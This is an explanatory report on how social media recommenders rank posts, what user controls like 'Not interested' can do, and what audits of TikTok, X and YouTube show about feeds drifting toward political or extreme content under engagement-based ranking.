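# Why social media feeds drift toward political and extreme content, and whether user controls stop it

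## How does a feed choose posts, and what can a user tell it?

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. On most large platforms, software called a recommender selects and orders these items, largely by predicting what each person will watch, like or reply to. Platforms also offer user controls, which are buttons and settings that let people change what they see. The most familiar is the "Not interested" option on a single post. Users still report that political or extreme posts keep coming back after they have rejected them.

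Suppose someone marks every political video "Not interested" for a week. The videos become rarer, but a month later the feed holds as many as before. This has several possible explanations. Political videos may have become more common across the platform, say because an election is near, and there could be even more in the feed without the clicks. The clicks may have had no effect, and the quieter week was a coincidence. Or the clicks may have worked but their effect faded, perhaps after the person stopped clicking and watched a political video or two to the end. The person can't tell which explanation is right from their own feed alone.

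Real users describe similar problems. In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about content they could not get rid of, a problem they call "algorithmic persistence". One recalled five weeks of videos on a subject after searching for it once. Another kept getting videos about antibiotics after a friend once borrowed the phone to look up a health problem. Vera and Ghosh recruited people who already had such a complaint, so the interviews show that the experience exists, but not how common it is or what causes it.

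### From a billion posts to one screen

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three idealised models of how posts reach a feed. Under the subscription model, users see posts from the accounts they follow. The network model adds posts that those accounts reshare. Under the algorithmic model, the platform shows the posts it predicts will draw the most engagement (measured behaviour such as watching, liking, replying or sharing), no matter who posted them.

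Real platforms mix these models. TikTok's For You page comes close to the algorithmic one, while *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Instagram's feed as a blend of recommendations and posts from followed accounts. X (2026) says its "For You" feed combines in-network posts, from accounts the user follows, with out-of-network posts, from accounts the user does not follow. X also has a separate "Following" feed (R Street Institute, 2025). A strictly chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no engagement ranking. On the mixed feeds, a person who follows no political accounts can still receive out-of-network political posts.

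The recommender first retrieves candidates, the posts it might show, because there isn't time to examine every post closely. According to *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026), LinkedIn's index holds over a billion items, and the viewer's network narrows them to tens of thousands. A fast model then has about 120 milliseconds to score those and pass a few hundred to the ranking stage. A post dropped before ranking is never shown, even if the ranking stage would have scored it highly.

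A ranking model then predicts how the viewer would react to each remaining candidate. It estimates the probability of actions such as a like, a comment or a visit to the author's profile, and quantities such as expected viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reduces the logic to how similar users engaged with similar posts. The model judges similarity mostly by past behaviour. Two people count as alike if they engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts count as alike if the same people engaged with them. If people with similar viewing habits also watch political clips, those clips will score well, even if the model has no concept of politics.

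Next the recommender combines the predictions into one number per post. Meta's engineers call the formula a value model. In its basic form the score of a candidate c is

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

where each p is a predicted reaction and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that reaction. An invented example shows what the weights do. Post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply; for post B the chances are 4 and 3 percent. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B comes first. Cut the reply weight to 2 and A leads by 0.12 to 0.10, although the viewer and both posts are the same as before. The predictions are forecasts, whereas the weights are a judgment by the platform, a distinction that *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) draws for X. On Instagram, Meta tunes the weights in online tests against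 a few headline metrics.

Part of each prediction reflects the viewer's general habits more than the post. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's like prediction and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so someone who likes nearly everything gets high like predictions for nearly everything. To correct for this, they kept the raw prediction and added a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds the viewer's baseline. In live tests, using both terms beat using either one alone in 11 of 13 comparisons, judged by point estimates. They also report that, because the score is a formula, engineers can add a term through a configuration change that goes live within hours. When a feed looks different after a month, as with the returning videos, the formula may have changed.

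A feed also applies filters and ordering rules. Grover and Wang, two of TikTok's product heads, write that the company keeps some videos out of the For You feed because it considers them unsuitable for a broad audience. It also generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator, and when several videos on a theme such as sadness or extreme dieting appear together, it replaces some with videos on other topics. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes this last stage, re-ranking, as taking into account how posts relate to each other. For example, if one author wrote all the top candidates, the recommender may mix in posts by other authors.

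Platforms also insert unfamiliar material to find out whether a user likes it, so a rejected topic could return even if the recommender had registered the rejection correctly. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) describes novelty as one of four design choices that distinguish feeds from one another. The other three are whether a platform seeks active responses or long viewing, how narrowly it targets, and how strongly it favours recent posts.

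### Watching, skipping and saying so

The recommender uses whatever the user does next as evidence for later predictions. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a like or a "Not interested" click. An implicit signal is behaviour the recommender uses to infer interest, such as watch time or skipping. Both kinds can be negative feedback, meaning any sign that the user does not want something.

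YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys among its main signals, and its homepage relies primarily on watch history. It does not say how much weight it gives one rejection relative to an hour of viewing. TikTok (2023) also says it adjusts its recommendations when users say they are not interested. Viewing produces far more signals than explicit rejection does. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of over half a million videos. A week of diligent clicking might add a hundred explicit rejections. These counts don't show which kind of signal has more influence, because a recommender can give a click far more weight than a skip.

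People also send implicit signals on purpose. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty-one marked posts as "Not interested", and 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence the recommender, which the study calls intentional implicit feedback. But implicit signals don't show why someone swiped or kept watching. Someone who watches a political clip to the end out of anger leaves the same watch time as someone who enjoyed it. One of Vera and Ghosh's interviewees suspected that a video looping on an unattended phone had counted as interest.

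Researchers classify likes differently. Li and colleagues treat likes as implicit feedback, since people often like a post without thinking about the recommender. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) treat them as explicit in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a study of TikTok.

### How far each control reaches

Controls differ in how much of the feed a single action changes. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* lists the platform's controls, and TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) introduces topic settings and stronger keyword filters.

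| Scope | Examples | What can still appear |
|---|---|---|
| One post | "Not interested" | Similar posts, unless the recommender generalises from the click |
| One account | "Don't recommend channel" on YouTube; blocking; unfollowing | The same subject from other accounts |
| One topic | Topic settings and keyword filters on TikTok | The topic at a lower rate; posts that avoid the filtered words |
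| The whole history | Deleting watch history on YouTube; refreshing the feed on TikTok | Topics that new behaviour brings back |
| The ranking method | The "Following" feed on X; switching off personalisation on Xiaohongshu | Political posts from followed accounts or posts with wide general appeal |

The person in the opening case wants to see less of a topic, but the button they use applies to one post. The recommender has to infer whether they disliked the subject, the speaker, the tone or just the repetition. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees noticed that closely related posts stopped while somewhat related ones continued, and she and another participant said they often had to use the button several times before it worked. The label's meaning also varies. Grover and Wang describe "not interested" on TikTok as a way to skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular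 sound, while YouTube describes it more loosely as information about what to avoid. On TikTok, the option is in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that many people may never find it there.

Broader controls come closer to what users want, but they are blunt or partial. TikTok says its topic settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". Its refresh function resets the feed to what a new user would see, then rebuilds it from new interactions, but keeps follows and existing settings. An expert interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation believes that refreshing deletes no data and that old topics return after a while, though this is an opinion, not a test result. YouTube users who delete their watch history and turn it off lose video recommendations on the homepage. Three of Li and colleagues' interviewees switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, but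 all of them switched it back on because the feed had become so much less relevant.

YouTube also lets users delete their past "Not interested" clicks, which means it stores them. It does not say how long a stored click affects the ranking.

### What it means for a feed to drift

Drift is a gradual change over time in the share of a feed taken by some kind of content. For their audit of TikTok, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, divide it into three measurable forms:

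- Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match the user's interests, whatever those interests are.
- Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between a polarising topic and a neutral one, on a scale from −1 (all neutral) to +1 (all polarising). The neutral topic in the audit is cooking.
- Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides within a polarising topic, on a similar scale.

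Suppose a user likes both cooking and politics. On the first day, 10 of the 100 videos in their feed are about politics, 10 are about cooking and 80 are about neither. A week later, 40 are about politics, 40 are about cooking and 20 are about neither. Political videos have quadrupled, but so have cooking videos, so the feed has drifted only toward the user's own interests. If the feed then shows 60 political videos and 20 cooking videos, it has drifted toward the polarising topic. If those 60 political videos go from an even split between left and right to 45 from one side and 15 from the other, the feed has drifted toward that side without showing more politics.

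A feed can become more political or more one-sided without becoming more extreme. It might fill up with budget debates and election explainers, or show only moderate videos from one side. To show that a feed has become more extreme, researchers have to grade its content, for instance by whether it endorses violence, and track that grade over time.

"Political" also needs a definition. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues asked 366 participants to mark the videos in their own feeds that they perceived as political. Pecher and colleagues instead used a language model, which classified US politics correctly in 96.5 percent of test cases. The two methods could give different counts of political posts for the same feed.

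### How researchers study a hidden system

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the recommender shows them. Because the researchers know each account's full history, they can change one action and see whether the recommendations change. Kaplan and colleagues also clone accounts by replaying one account's viewing history on several new ones. They then have the copies behave differently, with one skipping unwanted videos and another marking them "Not interested". This comes close to the comparison that the person in the opening case lacks.

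The weakness of these audits is that the accounts are artificial. Pecher and colleagues caution that a platform may treat new accounts differently, and that their results cover only one country, one period and one neutral topic. Their accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video, a much stronger signal than most people send. And because a script has no opinions, an audit cannot measure how a feed affects anyone's views.

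In data donation, real users hand over records of what a platform showed them. Like studies in which participants annotate their own feeds, such as that of Greenfield and colleagues, this method captures feeds shaped by years of ordinary use. Neither method can show what feed the same person would have had after behaving differently. If a donor's feed turned political, the cause may be the recommender or the donor's own behavior. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

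A randomised field experiment randomly assigns real users to different feeds or settings, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the change. It can measure effects on attitudes as well as on content. Platforms run such experiments routinely; Meta tests every new term in Instagram's value model this way, according to Chen and colleagues. To run them, outsiders need the platform's cooperation or software that alters the feed on the user's device. The results are averages over the weeks of the trial, which can hide opposite effects in different people. A trial that changes the feeds of a small group also leaves creators' incentives unchanged, so it cannot show what creators would post if everyone's feed changed.

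## Do feeds drift toward political or extreme content?

Most audits of political content measure skew, not drift. Skew is an imbalance at one moment or averaged over a period, such as a feed with twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. Drift is a change in the balance over time in the same account. A feed can be heavily skewed from its first day and never drift, so evidence of skew doesn't show whether a user is right to think that political videos are gradually becoming more common.

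### How TikTok handled four polarising topics

The TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues is one of the few that measure drift directly. The team ran 68 scripted accounts through US proxy servers, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. They scripted each September account to show interest in cooking and in one side of a polarising topic: US politics, vaccination, climate change or the claim that the earth is flat. The January accounts dealt only with US politics and watched videos from both sides.

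Each account established its interests by searching for its topic and watching, liking and bookmarking 25 matching videos. After waiting a day, it spent up to an hour a day on the For You page, for 15 days in September and nine in January. It did the same with matching videos there and skipped the rest after a second or two. Together, the accounts saw more than 80,000 different videos.

Half of the September accounts trained equally on both subjects, watching 25 cooking videos and then 25 on the polarising topic. Preference-aligned drift was strong, with videos that matched the accounts' interests quickly rising to around 70 percent of the feed, but nearly all of these videos were about cooking. After three days the accounts watched another 25 polarising videos, which made hardly any difference. Even the accounts with an interest in US politics received only a few political videos.

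The other 32 September accounts searched only for their polarising topic but still watched any cooking videos that appeared. Their results differed greatly across the four topics.

| Topic | Combined total for its ten commonest hashtags | Videos on the topic in the feed | Course over 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 31.1 million | 5,117 | Grew quickly after the first day to roughly 60–80% of the feed, then held steady |
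| Vaccination | 22.3 million | 126 | A few at the start; cooking passed half the feed only near the end |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 6 | Almost none throughout |
| Flat earth | 0.6 million | 735 | Increased at first; cooking overtook it after five days |

An appendix to the paper gives different totals (3,010, 121, 3 and 472) without explaining the difference, but the order of the topics is the same in both sets.

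On the scale for polarisation-topic drift, vaccination, climate change and flat earth all moved toward the neutral end, while US politics didn't move. Cooking settled at about a quarter of those feeds, and the ratio between the two subjects stayed stable. Toward the end of the third and sixth days, however, matching videos fell to about 20 percent of the feed and then recovered, which Pecher and colleagues interpret as TikTok trying out other material. A user who had clicked "Not interested" on one of those days could easily have thought that the button caused the drop and then stopped working.

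Popularity probably explains part of why US politics held its place and vaccination did not. Cooking hashtags total 177.6 million, almost six times the figure for US politics, so it isn't surprising that cooking tends to win. But vaccination is not far behind US politics on this measure and received about one fortieth as many recommendations. Flat earth, the least popular topic, received nearly six times as many recommendations as vaccination.

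Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may treat subjects prone to misinformation differently from subjects that are merely divisive. When they tested search phrases, some of them, often those about climate change, returned a notice that the topic was unavailable. This shows that TikTok restricts some of these subjects in search, but not that it restricts them in the For You feed. Hashtag totals are also a crude measure of the supply of videos because they accumulate over years, so a subject that peaked during the pandemic can look almost as large as one that is in the news every day. The difference between US politics and the other topics is large, but the audit doesn't show whether the cause is a moderation rule, a shortage of new videos or a weaker response from other viewers.

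The results for each side make it harder to accept misinformation as the full explanation. Accounts that trained on anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two vaccine videos in 15 days, which is what we would expect if misinformation were suppressed. But accounts that trained on flat-earth claims received far more flat-earth videos than accounts that trained on debunkings, which averaged eight. Pecher and colleagues think this may be partly because people post more videos promoting a flat earth than refuting it.

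Accounts trained on one side of US politics kept getting mostly videos from that side, with occasional videos from the other. This mix did not change over the 15 days, so the feeds strongly reinforced each account's side but did not drift further toward it. Left- and right-leaning accounts received similar numbers of videos from their own side.

The four January accounts were trained on equal numbers of left- and right-leaning videos. Their feeds started at about −0.7 on the stance scale, where −1 means every political video leans left, and ended at about −0.8. If the scale is linear, the left-leaning share rose from about 85 to 90 percent. Most of the imbalance was therefore present from the start, and the drift was small. Pecher and colleagues think US news at the time may have contributed. Four accounts over nine days provide too little data to distinguish the effect of a burst of news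 from a lasting tendency in the ranking.

### TikTok in the 2024 campaign

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found a tilt in the other direction. It analysed 323 runs with more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Each week, the researchers set up new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. On the first day, each partisan account played up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, it played whatever the For You page served. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the political training and served as controls.

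Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more from the opposing side, much of it attacking Democrats. According to *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2 percent of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8 percent of the time.

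The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found a Republican lead of about 20 percentage points in real TikTok feeds. That lead could arise without any partisan preference in the recommender if Republican videos were more popular. To test this, the researchers simulated 48 simple recommenders that picked videos at random, with odds proportional to a public measure of popularity such as likes, comments, shares or the channel's followers. Some also gave newer videos extra weight. Most of the simulations leaned Democratic, and the rest had a much smaller Republican lead than the real feeds.

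The researchers also checked whether Democrats were more interested in Republican videos than Republicans were in Democratic ones. They used comments as a stand-in for interest and found no sign of this. After they controlled for the share of comments from the opposing side, Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely to receive a video from the other party.

These checks rule out the most obvious popularity explanations, but only those that rest on public numbers. Watch time is private, so if viewers are more likely to finish Republican attack videos, a recommender that predicts viewing would favour them and none of the simulations would reveal it. The Republican training videos also came more often from independent creators, and the Democratic ones from officeholders, so an account that watched more independent creators may get a different feed for that reason alone. The team says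 it cannot tell whether the imbalance comes from deliberate design or from the way the recommender responds to what people post and watch.

The feeds of partisan accounts became more one-sided as the campaign went on. The researchers started with fresh accounts every week, so the trend is a difference between new accounts in spring and new accounts in autumn. It reflects a change on the platform or in what people posted, not drift within one person's feed.

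Within a single run, by contrast, political content jumped right after the training day and then declined as the account watched more videos, although it stayed well above the control group's level. It probably declined because these accounts watched everything, so their behaviour no longer showed a preference for politics. Pecher and colleagues' accounts liked every political video on their side and skipped unrelated ones, and their political share did not decline. Together, the results suggest that continued engagement keeps politics in the feed, but the audits differ in too many other ways to prove it.

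The team also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users in the United States. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side, which matches the audit. Self-reports can also reflect what people expect to see when their side's campaign is going well.

### X around two elections

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) examined 9.79 million posts from the "For You" feeds of 120 scripted accounts on X, collected between 2 October and 19 November 2024. Thirty accounts were left-leaning, 30 right-leaning, 30 balanced and 30 neutral. The neutral accounts followed no one, and the others followed a fixed set of news outlets and politicians. None of the accounts liked, clicked or replied to anything.

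Even the neutral accounts got political feeds. Among the 20 authors that X showed them most, right-leaning authors made up 30 percent of exposure and left-leaning authors 13 percent. Among the top 100, the figures were 31 and 21 percent. These figures give more weight to posts near the top of the feed, because people are more likely to see them.

For the accounts with a political leaning, Ye and colleagues calculated how much more often X showed each author to them than to the balanced accounts:

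a = (E₁ + 1) / (E₀ + 1) − 1

An author's score is (E₁ + 1)/(E₀ + 1) − 1, where E₁ is the author's exposure per 1,000 posts in, say, the left-leaning feeds and E₀ is the same author's exposure in the balanced feeds. An author with exposures of 5 and 3 scores 6/4 − 1, or 50 percent. Among the authors shown most often, those who gained exposure gained an average of 36.8 percent in left-leaning feeds and 30.3 percent in right-leaning ones. Most of these authors shared the account's politics.

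This comparison largely removes the effects of an author's popularity and posting volume, because both figures concern the same author over the same weeks. The result for neutral accounts isn't corrected for these effects. If right-leaning authors posted more or drew more reactions before the election, they might have appeared more often even in a feed that ranked posts without regard to politics. Since the accounts never reacted to what they saw, the audit measures a feed's starting skew but can't show how the feed changes with use.

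*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) used only two accounts, but compared what X showed with what politicians had posted. Both accounts followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. For four weeks in January 2025, the researchers saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour. The table gives the results for five of the parties.

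| Party | Accounts followed, out of those studied | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in the feed | Extra appearances per post after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 7 of 13 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 3.97 |
| SPD (centre-left, leading the government) | 9 of 71 | 12.5% | 1% | Not significant |
| Greens | 8 of 89 | 23.3% | 5.2% | Not significant |
| CDU (centre-right) | 9 of 72 | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.20 |
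| AfD (far right) | 8 of 67 | 15.2% | 37.9% | 1.09 |

Posting volume doesn't explain the AfD's lead, since the Greens posted more and appeared far less. Engagement explains some of it. AfD posts drew more likes and reposts on average, and engagement with them roughly doubled after Elon Musk, the owner of X, began to support the party in December 2024. The last column therefore comes from a regression that controls for views, likes, reposts, quotes and replies, and for whether the account followed the author.

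A small party effect remains, and its cause is unknown. Adding party to the model raised the share of variation it explains from 6 to 7 percent, and the other 93 percent depends on things the model leaves out, such as the content of the posts. The CSU, a mainstream conservative party, had an unexplained advantage of 1.30, larger than the AfD's, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that X favours the extremes. The BSW's raw share also calls for caution, because the accounts followed more than half of its politicians but only about one in eight of the AfD's. Controlling for likes is imperfect too, since a post gets likes partly because X shows it to people.

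Most posts in these feeds came from non-politicians, and only about a fifth came from accounts that the test accounts followed. Musk appeared most often. Among the 100 authors shown most, Prama and colleagues attribute 48 percent of appearances to AfD members or to supporters of the AfD, far-right ideology or conspiracy theories. The two test accounts had followed every party about equally, so this is fairly strong evidence that X showed them far-right authors they hadn't asked for. It is still evidence of a skew, and the study classified authors by affiliation without grading how extreme their posts were.

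Right-leaning accounts may do well on X because of characteristics other than their politics. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed 806 users' ranked and chronological feeds, which other researchers had collected in February 2023 for an audit of divisive content. Each user's two feeds came from the same moment. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feeds, but this advantage disappeared when the team controlled for other characteristics, chiefly how much agitating material an account posted, its verification status and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Left-leaning accounts still lost some reach.

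That doesn't make the ranking politically neutral. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, so the tilt may have arisen partly through his attention. In the same analysis, accounts gained reach if they posted more agitating material and lost reach if they posted more about politics. A ranked feed could therefore show more agitating content without showing more political content. These results describe Twitter just before it became X, and the company has changed its ranking since.

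### The dispute over YouTube

Much of the interest in auditing feeds began with YouTube. Efstratiou and colleagues recount that in 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues traced the site's recommendations to map pathways from pseudo-intellectual channels to the alt-right. The same year, Spinelli and Crovella reported that following a chain of recommendations led toward more extreme content. The popular idea that feeds lead people step by step to fringe content comes from this work.

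Later studies disputed the claim that recommendations lead users toward extreme content. Ledwich, Zaitsev and Laukemper (2022) found that personalised recommendations tended to lead toward mainstream and moderate videos, which were often more popular. A 2024 study compared bots that copied real users with bots that followed only recommendations, and also suggested that recommendations pull partisan users toward the centre. Haroon and colleagues (2023), however, trained accounts on five political positions from left to right and found that YouTube kept recommending videos that matched each one. On Twitter, Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared ranked and chronological feeds in an experiment with about two million users. They found that right-leaning politicians gained from ranking, but found no evidence that extreme groups did.

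These findings conflict less than they seem to. By following a chain of recommendations, researchers can show that a path to extreme videos exists, but not how many people take it or whether those people would have found the videos anyway through searches and subscriptions. Haroon and colleagues' result is about reinforcement, which can happen without any movement toward the extremes.

All of these studies are now historical, and repeating them on the current recommender would be difficult because YouTube has withdrawn the data access that made many of them possible. More recent work looks at Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) examined recommendations connected with the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election. According to a summary by Pecher and colleagues, the recommendations moved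 quickly toward entertainment and other non-political subjects.

That drift is away from politics. Similarly, cooking gradually displaced vaccination and climate change on TikTok. In both cases, a broadly popular subject replaced a contentious one. Not all political content is displaced this way, though. The TikTok accounts that started with US politics alone kept getting it for 15 days.

### Why the results conflict

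An account's starting interests can reverse the result within a single audit. On TikTok, accounts trained only on US politics got feeds dominated by politics, while accounts trained on both politics and cooking got almost none. Most real users have many interests, which makes them more like the mixed accounts. Audits that use only political accounts are therefore likely to overstate how much politics an ordinary person would see.

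The accounts' scripted behaviour also affects the results. Ye and colleagues' accounts did nothing, Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched everything, and Pecher and colleagues' accounts liked and bookmarked every matching video. A recommender that learns from behaviour will respond differently to each script, even with the same ranking formula. None of the scripts closely imitates someone who dislikes political videos but sometimes watches one to the end.

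Studies also differ in what they compare feeds with. Ye and colleagues found that X showed partisan accounts more like-minded authors than it showed balanced accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues compared each person's ranked feed with their chronological feed and found less separation between left and right in the ranked one, with partisan-sorting scores of 0.06 and 0.15 respectively. These findings are compatible, because a ranked feed can favour a user's own side and still be more mixed than the accounts that user chose to follow. The platform also changed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of comparison.

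Timing may explain why TikTok tilted Republican in 2024 and left in January 2026. A Democrat was president during the first audit and a Republican during the second. Attacks made up much of the cross-party content in 2024, so criticism of whoever is in power might spread easily. Neither team tested this, and the audits differ in other ways. If this is right, the direction of the tilt reflects the news more than a fixed political preference in the recommender. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Pecher's, warn of "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings" in the title of a paper on earlier TikTok audits.

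Some studies report movement toward the extremes. Pecher and colleagues cite Shin and Jitkajornwanich (2024), who found that TikTok moved users toward far-right content even when they hadn't looked for it. Pecher and colleagues' own audit found no comparable movement among accounts that started on one side of US politics, but it wasn't designed to detect any, because it recorded which side a video took and not how extreme it was.

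### Which kinds of drift have good support

The strongest evidence is that feeds drift toward what the user already prefers. A TikTok feed can adapt to an account's interests within days, and it can become mostly political if politics is the only clear interest. There is also good evidence that feeds reinforce the user's own political side, which separate audits found on both TikTok and X. This reinforcement seems to start early and then level off.

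There is good evidence that feeds have favoured one party or another during particular elections, including for new accounts that had expressed no preference. The evidence for a permanent bias toward one side is weak, at least on TikTok, where the direction differed between audits. On X, feeds tilted right in both the US and German audits, although popularity and Musk's own activity may explain part of this.

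There is little evidence that feeds generally drift toward politics regardless of what users do. The Shorts study and the results for most of the TikTok topics suggest the opposite. It is also unproven that feeds move steadily toward more extreme content. Early YouTube research suggested that they do, later studies found the opposite, and the recent election audits didn't measure whether content became more extreme over time.

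None of the recent audits followed an account that kept reacting to its feed for more than 15 days, so a return of political videos after a month, as in the opening example, would fall outside the period studied.

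## Why can ranking by engagement push a feed in that direction?

Ranking by engagement can favour political or hostile posts because they draw more of the reactions that the platform counts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms count reactions because their broader goal, keeping people entertained so that they see advertising, is too vague to decide which post comes next. Researchers have proposed several ways ranking by engagement could shift a feed, some with much better evidence than others.

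### Reacting to a post is not the same as wanting it

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter showed people with their stated preferences, meaning what they said they wanted to see. They collected the first ten posts from each of the 806 US users' ranked and chronological feeds, which Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalysed.

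Participants then judged all these posts, about 20 each, in random order. They said whether a post was political, which emotions its author expressed and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. For political posts, they also judged the slant and whether the post expressed hostility toward the other side. People could take part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the main results as percentages of the political posts in each feed.

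| Political posts that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility toward the other side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Ranking by engagement showed people angrier and more hostile political posts, but it didn't shut out the other side. It also barely changed how many political posts people saw, according to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues. A person could easily mistake the angrier feed for a more political one. The audit compared feeds at a single moment, so it can't show whether they drift over time.

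Participants liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). But they liked the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small, but they matter because Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. The ranking succeeded by that measure even though readers liked its choice of political posts less.

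Milli and colleagues also tested ranking posts by users' stated preferences. They scored each of a person's 20 or so posts 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked ones.

The improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the opposing side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility toward the opposing side stayed about the same, which left the new feeds calmer but more one-sided. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted posts by favoring the less hostile one reduced hostility without increasing the share of like-minded posts. Both versions could choose from only about 20 posts, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform has a much larger pool, which might include polite posts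 from the other side that people would be glad to see.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. A newer study suggests that the mismatch has survived X's later changes to the ranking. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). They asked participants about their personal values and used a language model to detect 19 values, such as tradition and caring, in the posts. They compared each person's ranking of these values with the ranking implied by the posts the feed favoured. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and −1 that they were exactly reversed.

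Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the "For You" feed tended to favour the ones that matched less well. The correlation for this extra exposure was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very small positive one for Republicans.

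Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to object, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with political posts may therefore see more of them, argue with those too, and be shown still more.

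The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The engagement analysis covers 961 reactions from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement. Nobody has yet tested the cycle in an experiment. In a summary from Stanford University (2026), Epstein says platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure, although it is not the same as a person's values.

### Staying longer and enjoying it less

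Even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could mistake engagement for enjoyment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping the host would take them away.

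Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. A visit to the platform then works as follows:

- After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items have no value to it.
- Each item also has a probability p of triggering system 1. If it does, the person moves on to the next item automatically.
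- If system 1 doesn't react, system 2 decides, and it leaves if it has had enough.

An item that the person still wants is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. The person sees an average of 1/(1 − q) wanted items, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. The average net benefit of a visit is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table works this out for invented values of v = 2 and W = 1.

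| Wanted items | Chance that an item triggers system 1 | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 19 | 29 | −9 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 1 | 19 | 17 |

Two of these visits last 19 items, but one is worth 17 and the other only 1. A platform that compares visit lengths can't tell them apart. It would also count a move from the first row to the second as an improvement, even though the user ends up worse off. In the third row, the person, using system 2, foresees that the visit will do more harm than good and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a heavy user might suddenly quit. Data on long-run retention could test that prediction.

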